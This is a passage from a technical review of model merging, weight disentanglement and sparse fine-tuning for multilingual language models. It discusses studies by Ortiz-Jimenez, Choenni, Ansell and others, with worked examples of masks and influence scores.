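Ren and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to smaller weight changes. On the mathematics task, the overall size of the weight change was 6.5 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 2.36 after supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. They also moved each model's weights in a random direction by the same distance as merging had, which did little harm to either kind of model. Moving a supervised model towards the merged one reduced its performance, so the problem was interference from the other task rather than general sensitivity to weight changes.

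Task vectors can merge well even when they are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions are almost unrelated, although Wu and colleagues partly blame near-orthogonality for the poor results of their reinforcement-learning models. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on easier and harder tasks that involve using apps. About 65% of the changed positions overlapped, but the cosine similarity of the task vectors was only 0.06 to 0.10. Two training runs can therefore change many of the same parameters in almost unrelated directions.

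McClendon's merged models did about as well as a model trained on both sets of tasks together. The test was too small to detect modest differences, since the trained models solved only 12% to 16% of its 168 tasks. The training used LoRA, which changes nearly all the weights in the matrices it is applied to, so the high overlap in the positions of the changed weights is weak evidence of what the models learned.

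The merging method also matters. If only one of two models changed a parameter, averaging cuts that change in half. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) introduced RAM, which averages each change only over the models that made it, so changes unique to one model stay at full strength. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, used RAM as part of the process for combining several reinforcement-learning specialists into one model. But RAM did not fix merging for the 7B models in the *Sparsity Curse* study, where it lowered GSM8K accuracy to 73.0% for the pair in the table.

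Specialist models trained with supervised fine-tuning can also interfere with each other when merged. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) combined five of them and identified interference between parameters as the main obstacle. These studies give no simple rule for using the number of changed parameters to predict how well models will combine.

### Weight disentanglement

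An older line of research measures interference directly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls a model weight-disentangled if each task vector affects the model's output only on inputs from its own task. For example, adding a task vector for recognizing cars should not change how the model classifies traffic signs.

For two tasks, they measure the departure from this ideal with a disentanglement error:

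ξ = D₁ + D₂

D₁ is the share of the first task's inputs on which the model's answer changes when the second task vector is added to the first. D₂ is the same for the second task, with the first task vector added. If 4% of the answers change on the first task and 6% on the second, the error is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The error comes closer to measuring modularity than update sparsity does, because it measures how the weight changes affect the model's answers. But a model can have a low error and still perform badly, because the error measures interference rather than quality.

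The team tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on eight image-classification tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the smallest version raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. On average, the merged model reached 76.5% of the accuracy that the separate fine-tuned models achieved on their own tasks.

To find out where this composability comes from, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly initialized networks. Fine-tuning still taught each network its own task to some extent, with an average accuracy of 48.5%. But adding the task vectors gave an accuracy of only 5.5%, almost the same as the 5.3% before any training. They conclude that weight disentanglement arises during pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning can then produce composable weight changes because the pre-trained network's behavior on different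 tasks can already be changed separately.

The way developers fine-tune the network can strengthen this property. Linearized fine-tuning replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its pre-trained weights:

f(lin)(x; θ) = f(x; θ(pre)) + (θ − θ(pre)) · ∇f(x; θ(pre))

The gradient ∇f measures how much each parameter affects the output near its starting value. In this approximation, the combined effect of two task vectors is exactly the sum of their separate effects. This removes one source of interference, although the vector for one task could still change the model's output on inputs from another.

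| CLIP version | Eight task vectors, ordinary fine-tuning | Eight task vectors, linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 85.1% | 88.5% |

Linearized fine-tuning also made it easier to remove a skill by subtracting its task vector. In the smallest model, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on a separate control task was about 61% in both cases. This is evidence that linearized fine-tuning makes skills more separable as well as more composable, but only for image classification.

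Later research has tried to encourage disentanglement during training. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that disentanglement occurs if different tasks rely on different internal features, and adds a penalty that pushes weight changes towards orthogonality. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a different penalty to linearized fine-tuning.

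Sparse fine-tuning can also make task vectors easier to combine if the mask is well chosen. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) found that, in the vision models it tested, sparse fine-tuning gave a lower disentanglement error overall than either ordinary or linearized fine-tuning. The mask was designed for this purpose, whereas the sparsity in reinforcement learning results from rounding.

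## Why is sparse fine-tuning called a modularization technique?

With sparse fine-tuning, a developer can give each language or task its own subnetwork and train only that subnetwork on its examples. Researchers developed the method largely for multilingual models, in which many languages compete for the same parameters. They call it a modularization technique because it controls which languages share which parameters. In studies since 2019 it has usually improved accuracy, and one version produces weight changes that still work when added together. Most of these studies did not test whether the subnetworks became more specialized.

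### Languages that compete for parameters

For each batch of training examples, the gradient shows how much the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter. Training then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Two languages' gradients conflict if their cosine similarity is negative, because in that case a step that lowers the loss on one language tends to raise it on the other.

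Suppose a Spanish batch has the gradient (4, 1) for two parameters, and a Korean batch has (−1, 1). Lowering the second parameter would reduce both losses, but the two languages need opposite changes to the first. The cosine similarity between the gradients is −3 / (√17 × √2), or about −0.51. Their average is (1.5, 1), and a small gradient descent step using this average lowers the Spanish loss but raises the Korean loss.

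A mask can remove this conflict. If the network switches off the first parameter whenever it processes Korean, the Korean gradient becomes (0, 1), and the same kind of step helps both languages. Only stopping Korean batches from updating the first parameter isn't enough, because each Spanish update to it can still harm Korean as long as Korean inputs use it.

### How to find and train the subnetworks

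Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks for Low-Resource Dependency Parsing*, applied such masks to mBERT, a model that Google pre-trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so every language's mask has 144 entries. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on labeled examples in one language.
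2. Score the importance of each attention head.
3. Remove the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, and repeat until performance falls to 95% of its original level.
4. Save the remaining heads as that language's mask, then do the same for the other languages.
5. Train one model on all the languages. For examples in a given language, switch off the heads outside its mask and update only those inside it.

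The importance score is

importance(head) = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|

ξ is the head's mask variable, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. The derivative estimates how quickly the loss L would change if the head's contribution shrank slightly. If it is −0.4 on one example and 0.2 on another, the head scores 0.3. Without the absolute values, the two effects would partly cancel, and a head that matters for both examples would look unimportant.

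The derivative only describes small changes, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of turning a head off completely. Measuring performance after each round limits this error. The selected heads also varied with the random seed, so the team ran the search four times per language and kept every head that appeared in any of the four masks.

The masks do not divide up the feed-forward blocks, where Armstrong and colleagues found neurons with strong language preferences.

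### An example with two languages and six heads

Suppose a model has six heads and scores 80% in Spanish and 60% in Korean after fine-tuning on each language separately. Pruning therefore stops at 76% for Spanish and 57% for Korean. Because the model has so few heads, the researcher removes one at a time. For simplicity, the importance scores stay the same between rounds.

| Head | Importance for Spanish | Importance for Korean | Languages that use and update it |
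|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Both |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Spanish |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Both |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | Korean |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Spanish |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Neither |

For Spanish, accuracy falls to 79% when the researcher removes head 6 and to 76% when the researcher also removes head 4, so the Spanish mask keeps heads 1, 2, 3 and 5. For Korean, accuracy is 57% after the researcher removes heads 6, 2 and 5, which leaves heads 1, 3 and 4.

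During joint training, only Spanish batches update heads 2 and 5, and only Korean batches update head 4. Batches in both languages update heads 1 and 3, so training on one language can help the other there but can still interfere with it.

This example shows the best argument for the label. Removing heads 2 and 5 cannot harm performance on Korean, because Korean inputs already run without them. These heads are separable by design, as long as the model uses the masks at test time. The arrangement also resembles other modular networks. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe such networks as separating computation from routing, which is the choice of modules to use. Here the heads do the computation, and the language's mask selects which heads to use.

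### Masks for tasks and translation

The idea began with tasks rather than languages. In *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to label parts of speech, names and phrases, with a separate mask for each task. The network started from random weights, except for its word vectors, so this was a forerunner of sparse fine-tuning rather than an example of it.

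| Training | Parts of speech | Names | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 95.09 | 89.36 | 89.92 |
| A separate network, pruned with the task's mask | 95.11 | 89.39 | 89.96 |
| One network, fully shared | 95.34 | 88.68 | 90.92 |
| One network, with a mask for each task | 95.56 | 90.35 | 91.55 |

Full sharing made the network worse at recognizing names, while the masks made it better at all three tasks. Pruning alone barely helped, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from knowledge shared between the tasks. The masks seem to have made sharing more useful, which is different from isolating the tasks.

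The masks helped most when the tasks had little in common. In one test, the team paired name recognition with the artificial task of predicting each word's position in its sentence. The name recognition score fell from 71.1 to 61.6 with full sharing but was 71.5 with masks. Masks beat full sharing by only 0.05 points for parts of speech and phrases, whose masks overlapped by 0.50, but by 0.4 points for parts of speech and names, whose masks overlapped by 0.18.

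Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation*, gave each translation direction its own mask. To make each mask, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on that direction and removed the weights with the smallest absolute values. They then used the masks to train a single model on all 36 directions between English and 18 other languages. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation's similarity to a human one from 0 to 100.

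| Model | No masks | Selected masks | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20.4 | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Larger | 23.5 | +0.6 | −1.6 |

The gains were largest for languages with the most training data. They were also larger in the smaller model, which fits the idea that languages compete for limited capacity. Using random masks to restrict each language to an arbitrary part of the network did not help.

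Parts of different masks also worked together. The model had never seen direct translations from French to Spanish, but its BLEU score for this direction rose from 6.4 to 23.0 when the encoder, which reads the text, used the French-to-English mask and the decoder, which writes the translation, used the English-to-Spanish mask. Much of this gain came from the model writing in the right language more often, 78% of the time with the masks compared with 15% without them. Across 30 such directions, the average gain was 8.3 points.

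For French to Chinese, replacing the encoder mask with another language's reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the decoder mask reduced it a lot. The decoder mask apparently helps by indicating which language the model should write in. These results are evidence that the masks are composable, but they do not show that each mask isolates knowledge of a language.

### Masks that only restrict updates

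Xu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *S4-Tuning*, kept the whole network on for every language and used the masks only to restrict updates. They scored each parameter h for a language by

importance(h) = |h × ∂L/∂h|

This approximates how much the loss would change if h were zero. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on English examples, then continued training it on 64 or 128 examples per class in each of the other languages.

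With 128 examples, sparse fine-tuning averaged 81.2% accuracy on a sentence-inference test in 15 languages, compared with 80.3% for full fine-tuning. In another test, the model had to find a sentence's translation by comparing internal representations. With 64 examples, it succeeded 66.1% of the time after sparse fine-tuning and 60.5% after full fine-tuning.

When the team also used the masks to switch off parameters, the model collapsed if fewer than 70% stayed on. Restricting only the updates does less damage, but it loses the separability of the six-head example. Parameters that only Spanish batches can update still affect Korean outputs, so removing them could make those outputs worse.

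The masks may improve results by reducing interference between languages, or they may reduce overfitting by letting fewer parameters change in response to a few examples. Xu and colleagues designed the method to do both. Randomly chosen subnetworks did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on sentence inference and slightly better on a paraphrase test, so having fewer trainable parameters probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

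### Fewer conflicts in parsing

Choenni and colleagues tested whether masks reduce interference in dependency parsing, where a model identifies which word each word depends on and how the two are related. They trained the model on English first, then on seven more languages. They then gave it 20 examples from each of 82 test datasets, which covered 70 languages. Most of these languages had no mask of their own, so the researchers used the mask of the most similar training language.

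The average score on the test datasets rose from 38.49 without masks to 41.32 with them. Over the last 50 steps of training, the share of language pairs with conflicting gradients fell from 42% to 26%. Some of this fall may be automatic, since a switched-off head has zero gradient and cannot contribute to a conflict.

Higher accuracy does not always come with fewer conflicts. Meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from a few examples, raised the average score to 40.68 without masks, even though conflicts increased to 55%. Adding fixed masks then lowered the score slightly, to 40.27.

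Masks could help a language by switching off unhelpful heads, or by protecting its heads from the other languages' updates. To separate these effects, the team applied masks either to one language or to the other six. The table shows results averaged over the seven training languages.

| Languages restricted to their subnetworks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Only the language being tested | 77.6 |
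| Only the other six | 77.8 |
| All seven | 78.5 |

Both effects are large, and they overlap. If they were independent, the two gains of about 3 points would add up to more than 6, but restricting all seven languages gave only 4. Protection from other languages therefore explains some of the improvement, but a language also benefits from its own mask when the others are unrestricted.

The choice of heads also mattered. Scores on the training languages were about 5% lower with random heads than with the selected ones. Giving each test language the mask of a random training language, instead of the most similar one, lowered the score on 78 of the 82 datasets, so the masks capture something about how languages are related.

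### Adapters and composable changes

An adapter is a more obvious kind of module because it consists of new parameters. Developers insert a small block after the feed-forward block in each layer, freeze the pre-trained model and train only the new blocks. In the version that Ansell and colleagues used for comparison in 2021, each adapter computes

adapter(h, r) = U · a(D · h) + r

h is the row of numbers that represents a token after normalization, and r is the output of the feed-forward block. The matrix D makes the row shorter, a is a simple nonlinear function, and U restores the original length. A framework called MAD-X trains one set of adapters for each language and one for each task, then stacks the two sets.

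An adapter's parameters belong to one language or task, and removing the adapter restores the original model. But adapters slow the network and can only transform what its layers have already computed. Sparse weight changes can alter the embeddings and attention heads directly, without adding anything to the finished network. The disadvantage is that two sparse changes may use the same parameters.

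Ansell and colleagues wanted sparse changes that could be combined as easily as adapters. Their method builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. After a trial run to select parameters, they reset the model to its pre-trained values and train only those parameters. Each language change covered 7.6 million parameters, or 4.3% of mBERT, as many as a language adapter has.

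Most of the languages tested had little available text and had not been part of pre-training. The table compares each method's average score at its best size.

| Test | Sparse task change alone | Task and language adapters | Sparse task and language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 51.3 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Dependency parsing | 39.1 | 54.6 | 57.1 |
| Names | 55.3 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| Sentence inference | 39.9 | 49.5 | 51.4 |

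Adding the language change improved every test by at least 11 points, which is strong evidence of composability. But the two changes were not entirely independent, because the researchers trained each task change on English examples with the English language change in place. They then replaced the English change with the one for the new language.

Composability also did not depend much on which parameters were chosen. When the team chose them at random, the combined changes scored 69.2 on parts of speech and 54.3 on parsing. They achieved 90% and 84% of the improvement that the selected parameters gave over the task change alone.

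If sparse changes combine well because they rarely overlap, changes that cover more parameters should do worse. Two random sets that each contain 5% of the parameters share about 5% of their members, while two sets of 30% share about 30%. Performance did fall markedly when the changes covered more than about 30% of the parameters, but Ansell and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could also explain this. Varying the overlap while keeping the number of changed parameters fixed would help separate the two explanations.

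### What the label means

Researchers use "modular" for different properties of these methods. Ansell and colleagues mainly mean that developers can combine separately trained changes. *DeFTX* (2025), which builds on their method, uses the word in the same sense when it calls the method "modular like adapters". In *Examining Modularity*, Choenni and colleagues instead link the method's popularity to its ability to guide sharing between languages and reduce interference. They write that adapters add modules to an existing model, whereas masks are meant to encourage modules to form during fine-tuning.

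Such subnetworks should become more specialized if each head learns from only one language, but few heads in the parsing study can have done so. The seven masks each switched off between 13 and 37 of the 144 heads, so the average head was in 5.9 of the seven subnetworks, and at most 26 heads could have been in just one.

The other subnetworks also overlapped heavily. In the main translation experiments, each mask kept 70% of the weights it covered, so any two masks had to share at least 57% of their weights. On the paraphrase test, where each subnetwork contained half the parameters, Xu and colleagues report overlaps of roughly 56% to 64% between languages. Two random subnetworks of that size would overlap by about 33%. The researchers' criterion therefore selected many of the same parameters for every language.

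With this much overlap, accuracy could improve because languages share more effectively, even if no subnetwork becomes more specialized. Accuracy is still the usual measure of success, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies sparse fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, also uses it. *Examining Modularity* instead measured how much each subnetwork relied on training examples in its own language, and found that sparse fine-tuning sometimes reduced this reliance.

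## Did sparse fine-tuning make language subnetworks more specialized when tested?

In the main direct test, sparse fine-tuning made only three of ten language subnetworks more specialized than full fine-tuning did, and it made two others much less specialized. Choenni and colleagues ran this test in *Examining Modularity*, which disputes the method's reputation as a modularization technique. They considered a Korean subnetwork, for example, specialized if its answers in Korean depended mainly on what the model learned from Korean examples.

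### Tracing an answer to its training examples

To measure this dependence, the researchers used TracIn, which estimates how much each training example helped or harmed the model's answer to a particular test example. A small training step on one example lowers the loss on a test example by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. TracIn adds up these dot products over training.

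Examples with very large gradients can dominate such a sum, and in multilingual training they may come mostly from one language. Choenni and colleagues therefore replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the gradients:

influence(z, test) = Σₑ cos(∇L(z, θₑ), ∇L(test, θₑ))

Here z is a training example, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and θₑ are the model's parameters at epoch e (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

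Suppose a test example has the gradient (1, 1), a French training example has (10, 0), and a Korean one has (2, 2). The French example looks more influential than the Korean one by dot product (10 versus 4), but cosine similarity reverses the order (0.71 versus 1). A negative score means the gradients conflict, so the training example counts as harmful.

For each test example, the team ranked all the training examples by score and kept the top 100. Specialization is the share of those 100 that are in the test example's language. They chose 100 because, in earlier experiments, it was the smallest number of examples whose removal consistently changed the model's confidence.

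*Multilinguality and Multiculturalism* (Choenni, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study as a chapter, gives an example of such a ranking. In the German test example, the model must decide whether "I'm not really sure why" implies "I am sure of the reason". The most influential training example is a German pair about not knowing the solution to something (score 2.40). Next are an English pair, "I don't know why" and "I know why" (2.34), and its Russian translation (2.30). The model apparently learned something about contradiction from all three languages. The scores are very close, so a small change in the gradients could alter which language comes first.

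### Three tasks in five languages each

The experiments used the base version of XLM-R, which has about 270 million parameters and 144 attention heads. For each task, the team fully fine-tuned one copy on 2,000 labeled examples in each of five languages.

| Task | Languages | Same content in every language? | Accuracy on development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | English, French, German, Russian, Spanish | Yes | 78% |
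| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | English, French, German, Korean, Spanish | Yes | 83% |
| MARC (is a product review positive or negative?) | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish | No | 90% |

If language made no difference, each language would supply about 20 of the top 100 examples. The XNLI and PAWS-X examples are translations of each other, so differences in subject matter can't explain a higher share for one language. On MARC, subject matter can contribute to a higher share. For example, Chinese reviews may influence answers about other Chinese reviews partly because they discuss similar products.

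The team then found a mask of attention heads for each language and trained with the masks, as in their parsing study. They computed influence scores for 500 test examples per language and compared two networks only on examples that both classified correctly, so the scores describe what led to correct answers.

### Specialization after full fine-tuning

The researchers first applied the masks to the fully fine-tuned models, which had trained without them. Switching off the heads outside a language's mask usually made the model rely a little more on that language's examples. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for English on PAWS-X, and the average over all 15 combinations of task and language was 3 points.

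English on XNLI was the only case with no increase. The English mask was hardly distinctive, since it contained every head in the German and Russian masks.

The team tested whether the choice of heads mattered by trying three random masks of the same size for German on PAWS-X. The German mask had raised reliance on German examples by 2 points, while each random mask lowered it by 1 point. The English and Korean masks left that reliance unchanged. The selected heads therefore had a different effect from random ones, but the difference was only 3 points, and the team ran this control for only one language. They chose German because its increase was weak, so random masks should have matched it easily.

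Choenni and colleagues describe this modularity as "naturally arising", because nothing in the training encouraged it. Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, doubt that such subnetworks reveal how the original model is organized. Finding a subnetwork starts with fine-tuning on one language, so the subnetwork could be a product of that fine-tuning.

TracIn scores examples from a training run, so the study has no equivalent measurement of XLM-R before fine-tuning. The results show that some specialization exists "naturally", in the sense of without masks during training, but not whether it came from pre-training or from full fine-tuning.

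### What changed after sparse fine-tuning

For the main experiment, the team dropped XNLI, where the masks had made the least difference. The table shows the percentage of the top 100 examples that were in the test language. The thesis gives figures for the model without masks and the changes from those figures, so the last two columns are sums of rounded numbers.

| Task and language | Full fine-tuning, no mask | Full fine-tuning, with mask | Sparse fine-tuning, with mask |
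|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, English | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| PAWS-X, French | 26 | 30 | 32 |
| PAWS-X, German | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| PAWS-X, Korean | 44 | 49 | 25 |
| PAWS-X, Spanish | 23 | 25 | 28 |
| MARC, Chinese | 77 | 79 | 69 |
| MARC, English | 28 | 31 | 30 |
| MARC, French | 31 | 38 | 30 |
| MARC, German | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| MARC, Spanish | 31 | 32 | 30 |

Choenni and colleagues compare the last column with the first. By that comparison, reliance on the test language fell for Korean on PAWS-X and for Chinese, French and Spanish on MARC. It rose in five cases and did not change for English on PAWS-X.

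But the first column comes from a model running without masks, so that comparison combines the effects of training with masks and running with them. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of training, because both use the same masks. In this comparison, reliance on the test language fell in seven of ten cases and rose by 2 or 3 points in the other three (French, German and Spanish on PAWS-X). The comparison is approximate, because the sets of correctly classified test examples differ slightly, but it supports the researchers' doubts more strongly than their own comparison does.

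Several of these changes are too small to mean much. The team does not report how much the shares vary between training runs, and the masks in its parsing study varied with the random seed. The larger falls are harder to dismiss: 24 points for Korean, 10 for Chinese, and 8 each for English on PAWS-X and French on MARC.

Every subnetwork still relied more on its own language than on any other. Only the Chinese subnetwork drew a majority of its most influential examples from its own language, although Choenni and colleagues describe the subnetworks as relying "mostly" on in-language data. The most influential examples for the Korean subnetwork were 25% Korean, 22% French, 20% Spanish, 19% German and 15% English, which is close to an even split.

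The team also examined each epoch separately. After full fine-tuning on PAWS-X, German, French and Spanish relied on each other's examples, while Korean and English remained more isolated. With sparse fine-tuning, all five languages shared more. The masks apparently made Korean share more with the other languages, though developers might have expected them to isolate it further.

However, the influence increased in only one direction. Korean answers drew more on the European languages, but Korean examples became 2 to 5 points less influential for all four of them. On MARC, Chinese examples' share of the other languages' top 100 also fell by 5 to 8 points, while their share of the 100 most harmful examples for those languages rose from 19–23% to 28–34%. These figures don't suggest that the masks protected the European languages from Chinese, though they also don't show that the total harm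 increased, since they are shares of a fixed number of examples.

### What the accuracy gains are measured against

Choenni and colleagues report that sparse fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 3.6 points on PAWS-X and 1.2 points on MARC. They used masks in testing whether the model had been trained with or without them, and the appendix gives the accuracy of each language's subnetwork in both cases.

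| PAWS-X test language | Subnetwork after full fine-tuning | Subnetwork after sparse fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.6% | 83.0% | +4.4 |
| French | 82.1% | 79.8% | −2.3 |
| German | 68.0% | 78.8% | +10.8 |
| Korean | 67.1% | 69.9% | +2.8 |
| Spanish | 78.2% | 80.5% | +2.3 |
| Average | 74.8% | 78.4% | +3.6 |

German accounts for most of the improvement, and the other four languages gained 1.8 points on average. On MARC, every language improved by 0.7 to 1.6 points. These gains average 1.1 points, slightly less than the 1.2 in the paper's text.

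The comparison therefore shows that a network run with masks does better if it was also trained with them, which is unsurprising because the remaining heads can adjust during training to the absence of the others. It does not show that sparse fine-tuning beats full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models scored 83% on PAWS-X and 90% on MARC without masks, while the subnetworks scored 78.4% and about 75.7% after sparse fine-tuning. These gaps are approximate because the first pair of scores comes from development sets and the second from test sets, but the MARC gap is large. In the parsing study, by contrast, models with masks outperformed a model without any.

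### Random subnetworks specialized much more

The team repeated sparse fine-tuning on PAWS-X with random masks. They shuffled each language's mask, which changed which heads were active but not how many. The table compares the resulting reliance on the test language.

| PAWS-X test language | Selected masks | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 97% |
| French | 32% | 40% |
| German | 27% | 32% |
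| Korean | 25% | 68% |
| Spanish | 28% | 37% |

By the study's definition, the random subnetworks were more specialized in every language. They were also nearly useless, averaging about 56% accuracy on a task with two possible answers. Sparse fine-tuning can therefore produce highly specialized subnetworks, but a developer who chose masks to maximize this measure of specialization could get a much worse model.

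Choenni and colleagues suggest that a random subnetwork lacks the heads needed to process a language, so it has to learn the language and the task together. It would then use up the examples in its own language before benefiting from examples in other languages. They did not test this explanation directly.

The low accuracy also makes the influence scores harder to interpret. The team calculated them only for correct answers, and a network that guessed would get about half the examples right. Many of these answers may therefore not reflect a learned skill that can be traced back to the training data. The 97% for English may simply mean that the network had barely learned the task. Random masks did much less harm in the parsing study, but they also switched off fewer heads.

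### Does specialization reduce accuracy?

On both tasks, more specialized networks had lower accuracy. The paper concludes that the benefit of sparse fine-tuning comes from sharing between languages. A subnetwork has fewer attention heads, so the model has to store knowledge in a form that several languages can use.

However, the data points in this comparison come from every language at several stages of training. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 60% and an own-language share of 50% after one epoch, and 80% and 25% after five. Accuracy and specialization would be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other, because both change during training. Differences between languages could also produce a negative correlation. Korean and Chinese had the highest own-language shares after full fine-tuning, and their subnetworks had the lowest accuracy, perhaps because XLM-R handles those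 languages less well in general.

A better test is whether the languages that lost the most specialization gained the most accuracy. The figures for the two tasks disagree.

- On PAWS-X, there is almost no relationship. With the same masks in place, Korean lost 24 points of specialization and gained 2.8 points of accuracy, while German became slightly more specialized and gained 10.8.
- On MARC, Chinese and French lost the most specialization and gained the most accuracy. But their gains were 1.6 and 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 for the other languages.

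The researchers point to French on PAWS-X, which became more specialized and was the only language to lose accuracy. The German result is an equally clear counterexample. With five languages per task, neither case establishes a general trade-off between specialization and accuracy.

Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence that sharing between languages helps. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that experts in the early and late layers specialize by language, while those in the middle layers serve all languages. Changing the routers' choices in other languages to imitate those for English consistently improved performance. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger causal evidence than a correlation. The study did not involve sparse fine-tuning, but it suggests that the best balance between specialization and sharing may differ from layer to layer, which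 a single figure for a whole subnetwork would hide.

### Overlapping subnetworks share more

If sparse fine-tuning works by guiding sharing, languages with similar subnetworks should influence each other more. The team measured the similarity of two masks as

similarity = shared heads / √(heads in mask 1 × heads in mask 2)

The German and Korean masks for PAWS-X each contain 102 heads and share 81, so their similarity is 81 / 102, or 0.79. Similarities ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 on PAWS-X and from 0.65 to 0.90 on MARC. Random masks of the same sizes would average between 0.61 and 0.71 on PAWS-X, so the pruning procedure selected many of the same heads for different languages.

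Pairs of languages with more similar masks had more positive influence on each other, and similarity in some layers predicted this influence better than similarity in others. Mask similarity was not strongly correlated with negative influence, which suggests that developers could increase useful sharing without also increasing interference.

Part of the positive link may be automatic, because during sparse fine-tuning a French batch can change a head that Spanish uses only if the head is in both masks. More overlap therefore gives the languages more opportunity to influence each other. Related languages may also have similar masks and similar examples for the same underlying reason. Training on the same languages while varying the mask overlap would help distinguish these explanations.

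Choenni and colleagues tried to control sharing by combining masks after training. They made a mask for a pair of languages by keeping only the heads that both used, or all the heads that at least one used. This mostly failed, with no clear benefit for pairs whose separate subnetworks had not already encouraged sharing.

They report success for two pairs when they kept only the heads in both masks. For Spanish and French on PAWS-X, each language's influence on the other was 1 to 2 points higher than with separate masks. For German and English on MARC, the figures in the thesis do not show an increase. English influence on German was 1 point higher than in the fully fine-tuned model, compared with 4 points higher with the German mask alone. The subnetworks were therefore not composable in this sense. This test differs from adding separately trained weight changes, which worked well for Ansell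 and colleagues.

### Influence is not separability

A subnetwork can rely heavily on examples in one language without containing parts that only that language uses. The Chinese mask for MARC shares 57 of its 60 heads with the Spanish mask, so at most three heads could belong to Chinese alone. Yet 69% of the most influential examples for Chinese were Chinese. Similarly, English examples made up 97% of the 100 most influential examples for the random English subnetwork on PAWS-X, even though a random mask of its size would share, on average, 54 to 62 of its 88 heads with each of the other languages' masks.

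The fall in Korean specialization does not show whether the Korean subnetwork became easier or harder to separate from the others, because influence scores describe where a network's knowledge came from, not what happens when a part is removed. Armstrong and colleagues tested separability by switching off language neurons. Choenni and colleagues could have run a similar test by disabling the heads in the Korean mask and measuring the loss in each language before and after sparse fine-tuning.

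The measure also considers only the top 1% of training examples, which can give a different picture from the rest. In the fully fine-tuned MARC model, 77% of the top 100 examples for Chinese were Chinese. But when Choenni averaged the influence of all 2,000 training examples in each language, Chinese reviews had slightly less influence on Chinese test examples (0.542) than Spanish (0.577) or French (0.576) reviews did. Sparse fine-tuning could change the top 100 a great deal without changing each language's average influence, or the reverse.

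### How far the result might generalize

The masks covered only the attention heads, which hold about 28 million of XLM-R's 270 million parameters. Training on any language could still update the feed-forward blocks and the embeddings. If most language-specific learning happens there, masking the attention heads would do little to separate languages.

Other versions of sparse fine-tuning restrict different parameters. Tan and colleagues apply masks to the feed-forward blocks, choosing neurons by how often they are active on each language pair. This avoids fine-tuning a separate model for each pair. In a test with eight languages, their method improved translation into English by 1.7 BLEU points over a model without masks, compared with 1.2 for the method of Lin, Wu and colleagues. Translation out of English improved by 0.3 points with Tan and colleagues' method and worsened by 0.2 with the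 other. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages* goes further by freezing the attention blocks and training only language-specific neurons in the feed-forward blocks. This kind of sparse fine-tuning might increase specialization even though masks on attention heads usually did not.

The choice of tasks may also matter. Computing influence scores takes a lot of computation, and TracIn scores whole training examples, so Choenni and colleagues used small datasets and simple classification tasks. Deciding whether a review is positive probably requires similar knowledge in every language. According to the thesis, language modeling and dependency parsing, which depend more on the details of each language, might show more specialization after sparse fine-tuning.

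Choenni and colleagues concluded in both their November 2023 preprint and the version published in June 2024 that sparse fine-tuning can reduce specialization in favor of more sharing. The thesis repeats the main results. No later study appears to have repeated the influence measurements on a larger model or on a text-generation task.

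## Do other multilingual studies find separate parts for separate languages?

Other multilingual studies find neurons, layers and experts that serve some languages more than others, but these parts overlap, and related languages often share them. The separation is usually clearest near a model's output, where the model has to produce words in a particular language. Only some of this evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning, because many of the studies examined pre-trained models or continued training them on raw text.

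### Overlapping subnetworks in mBERT

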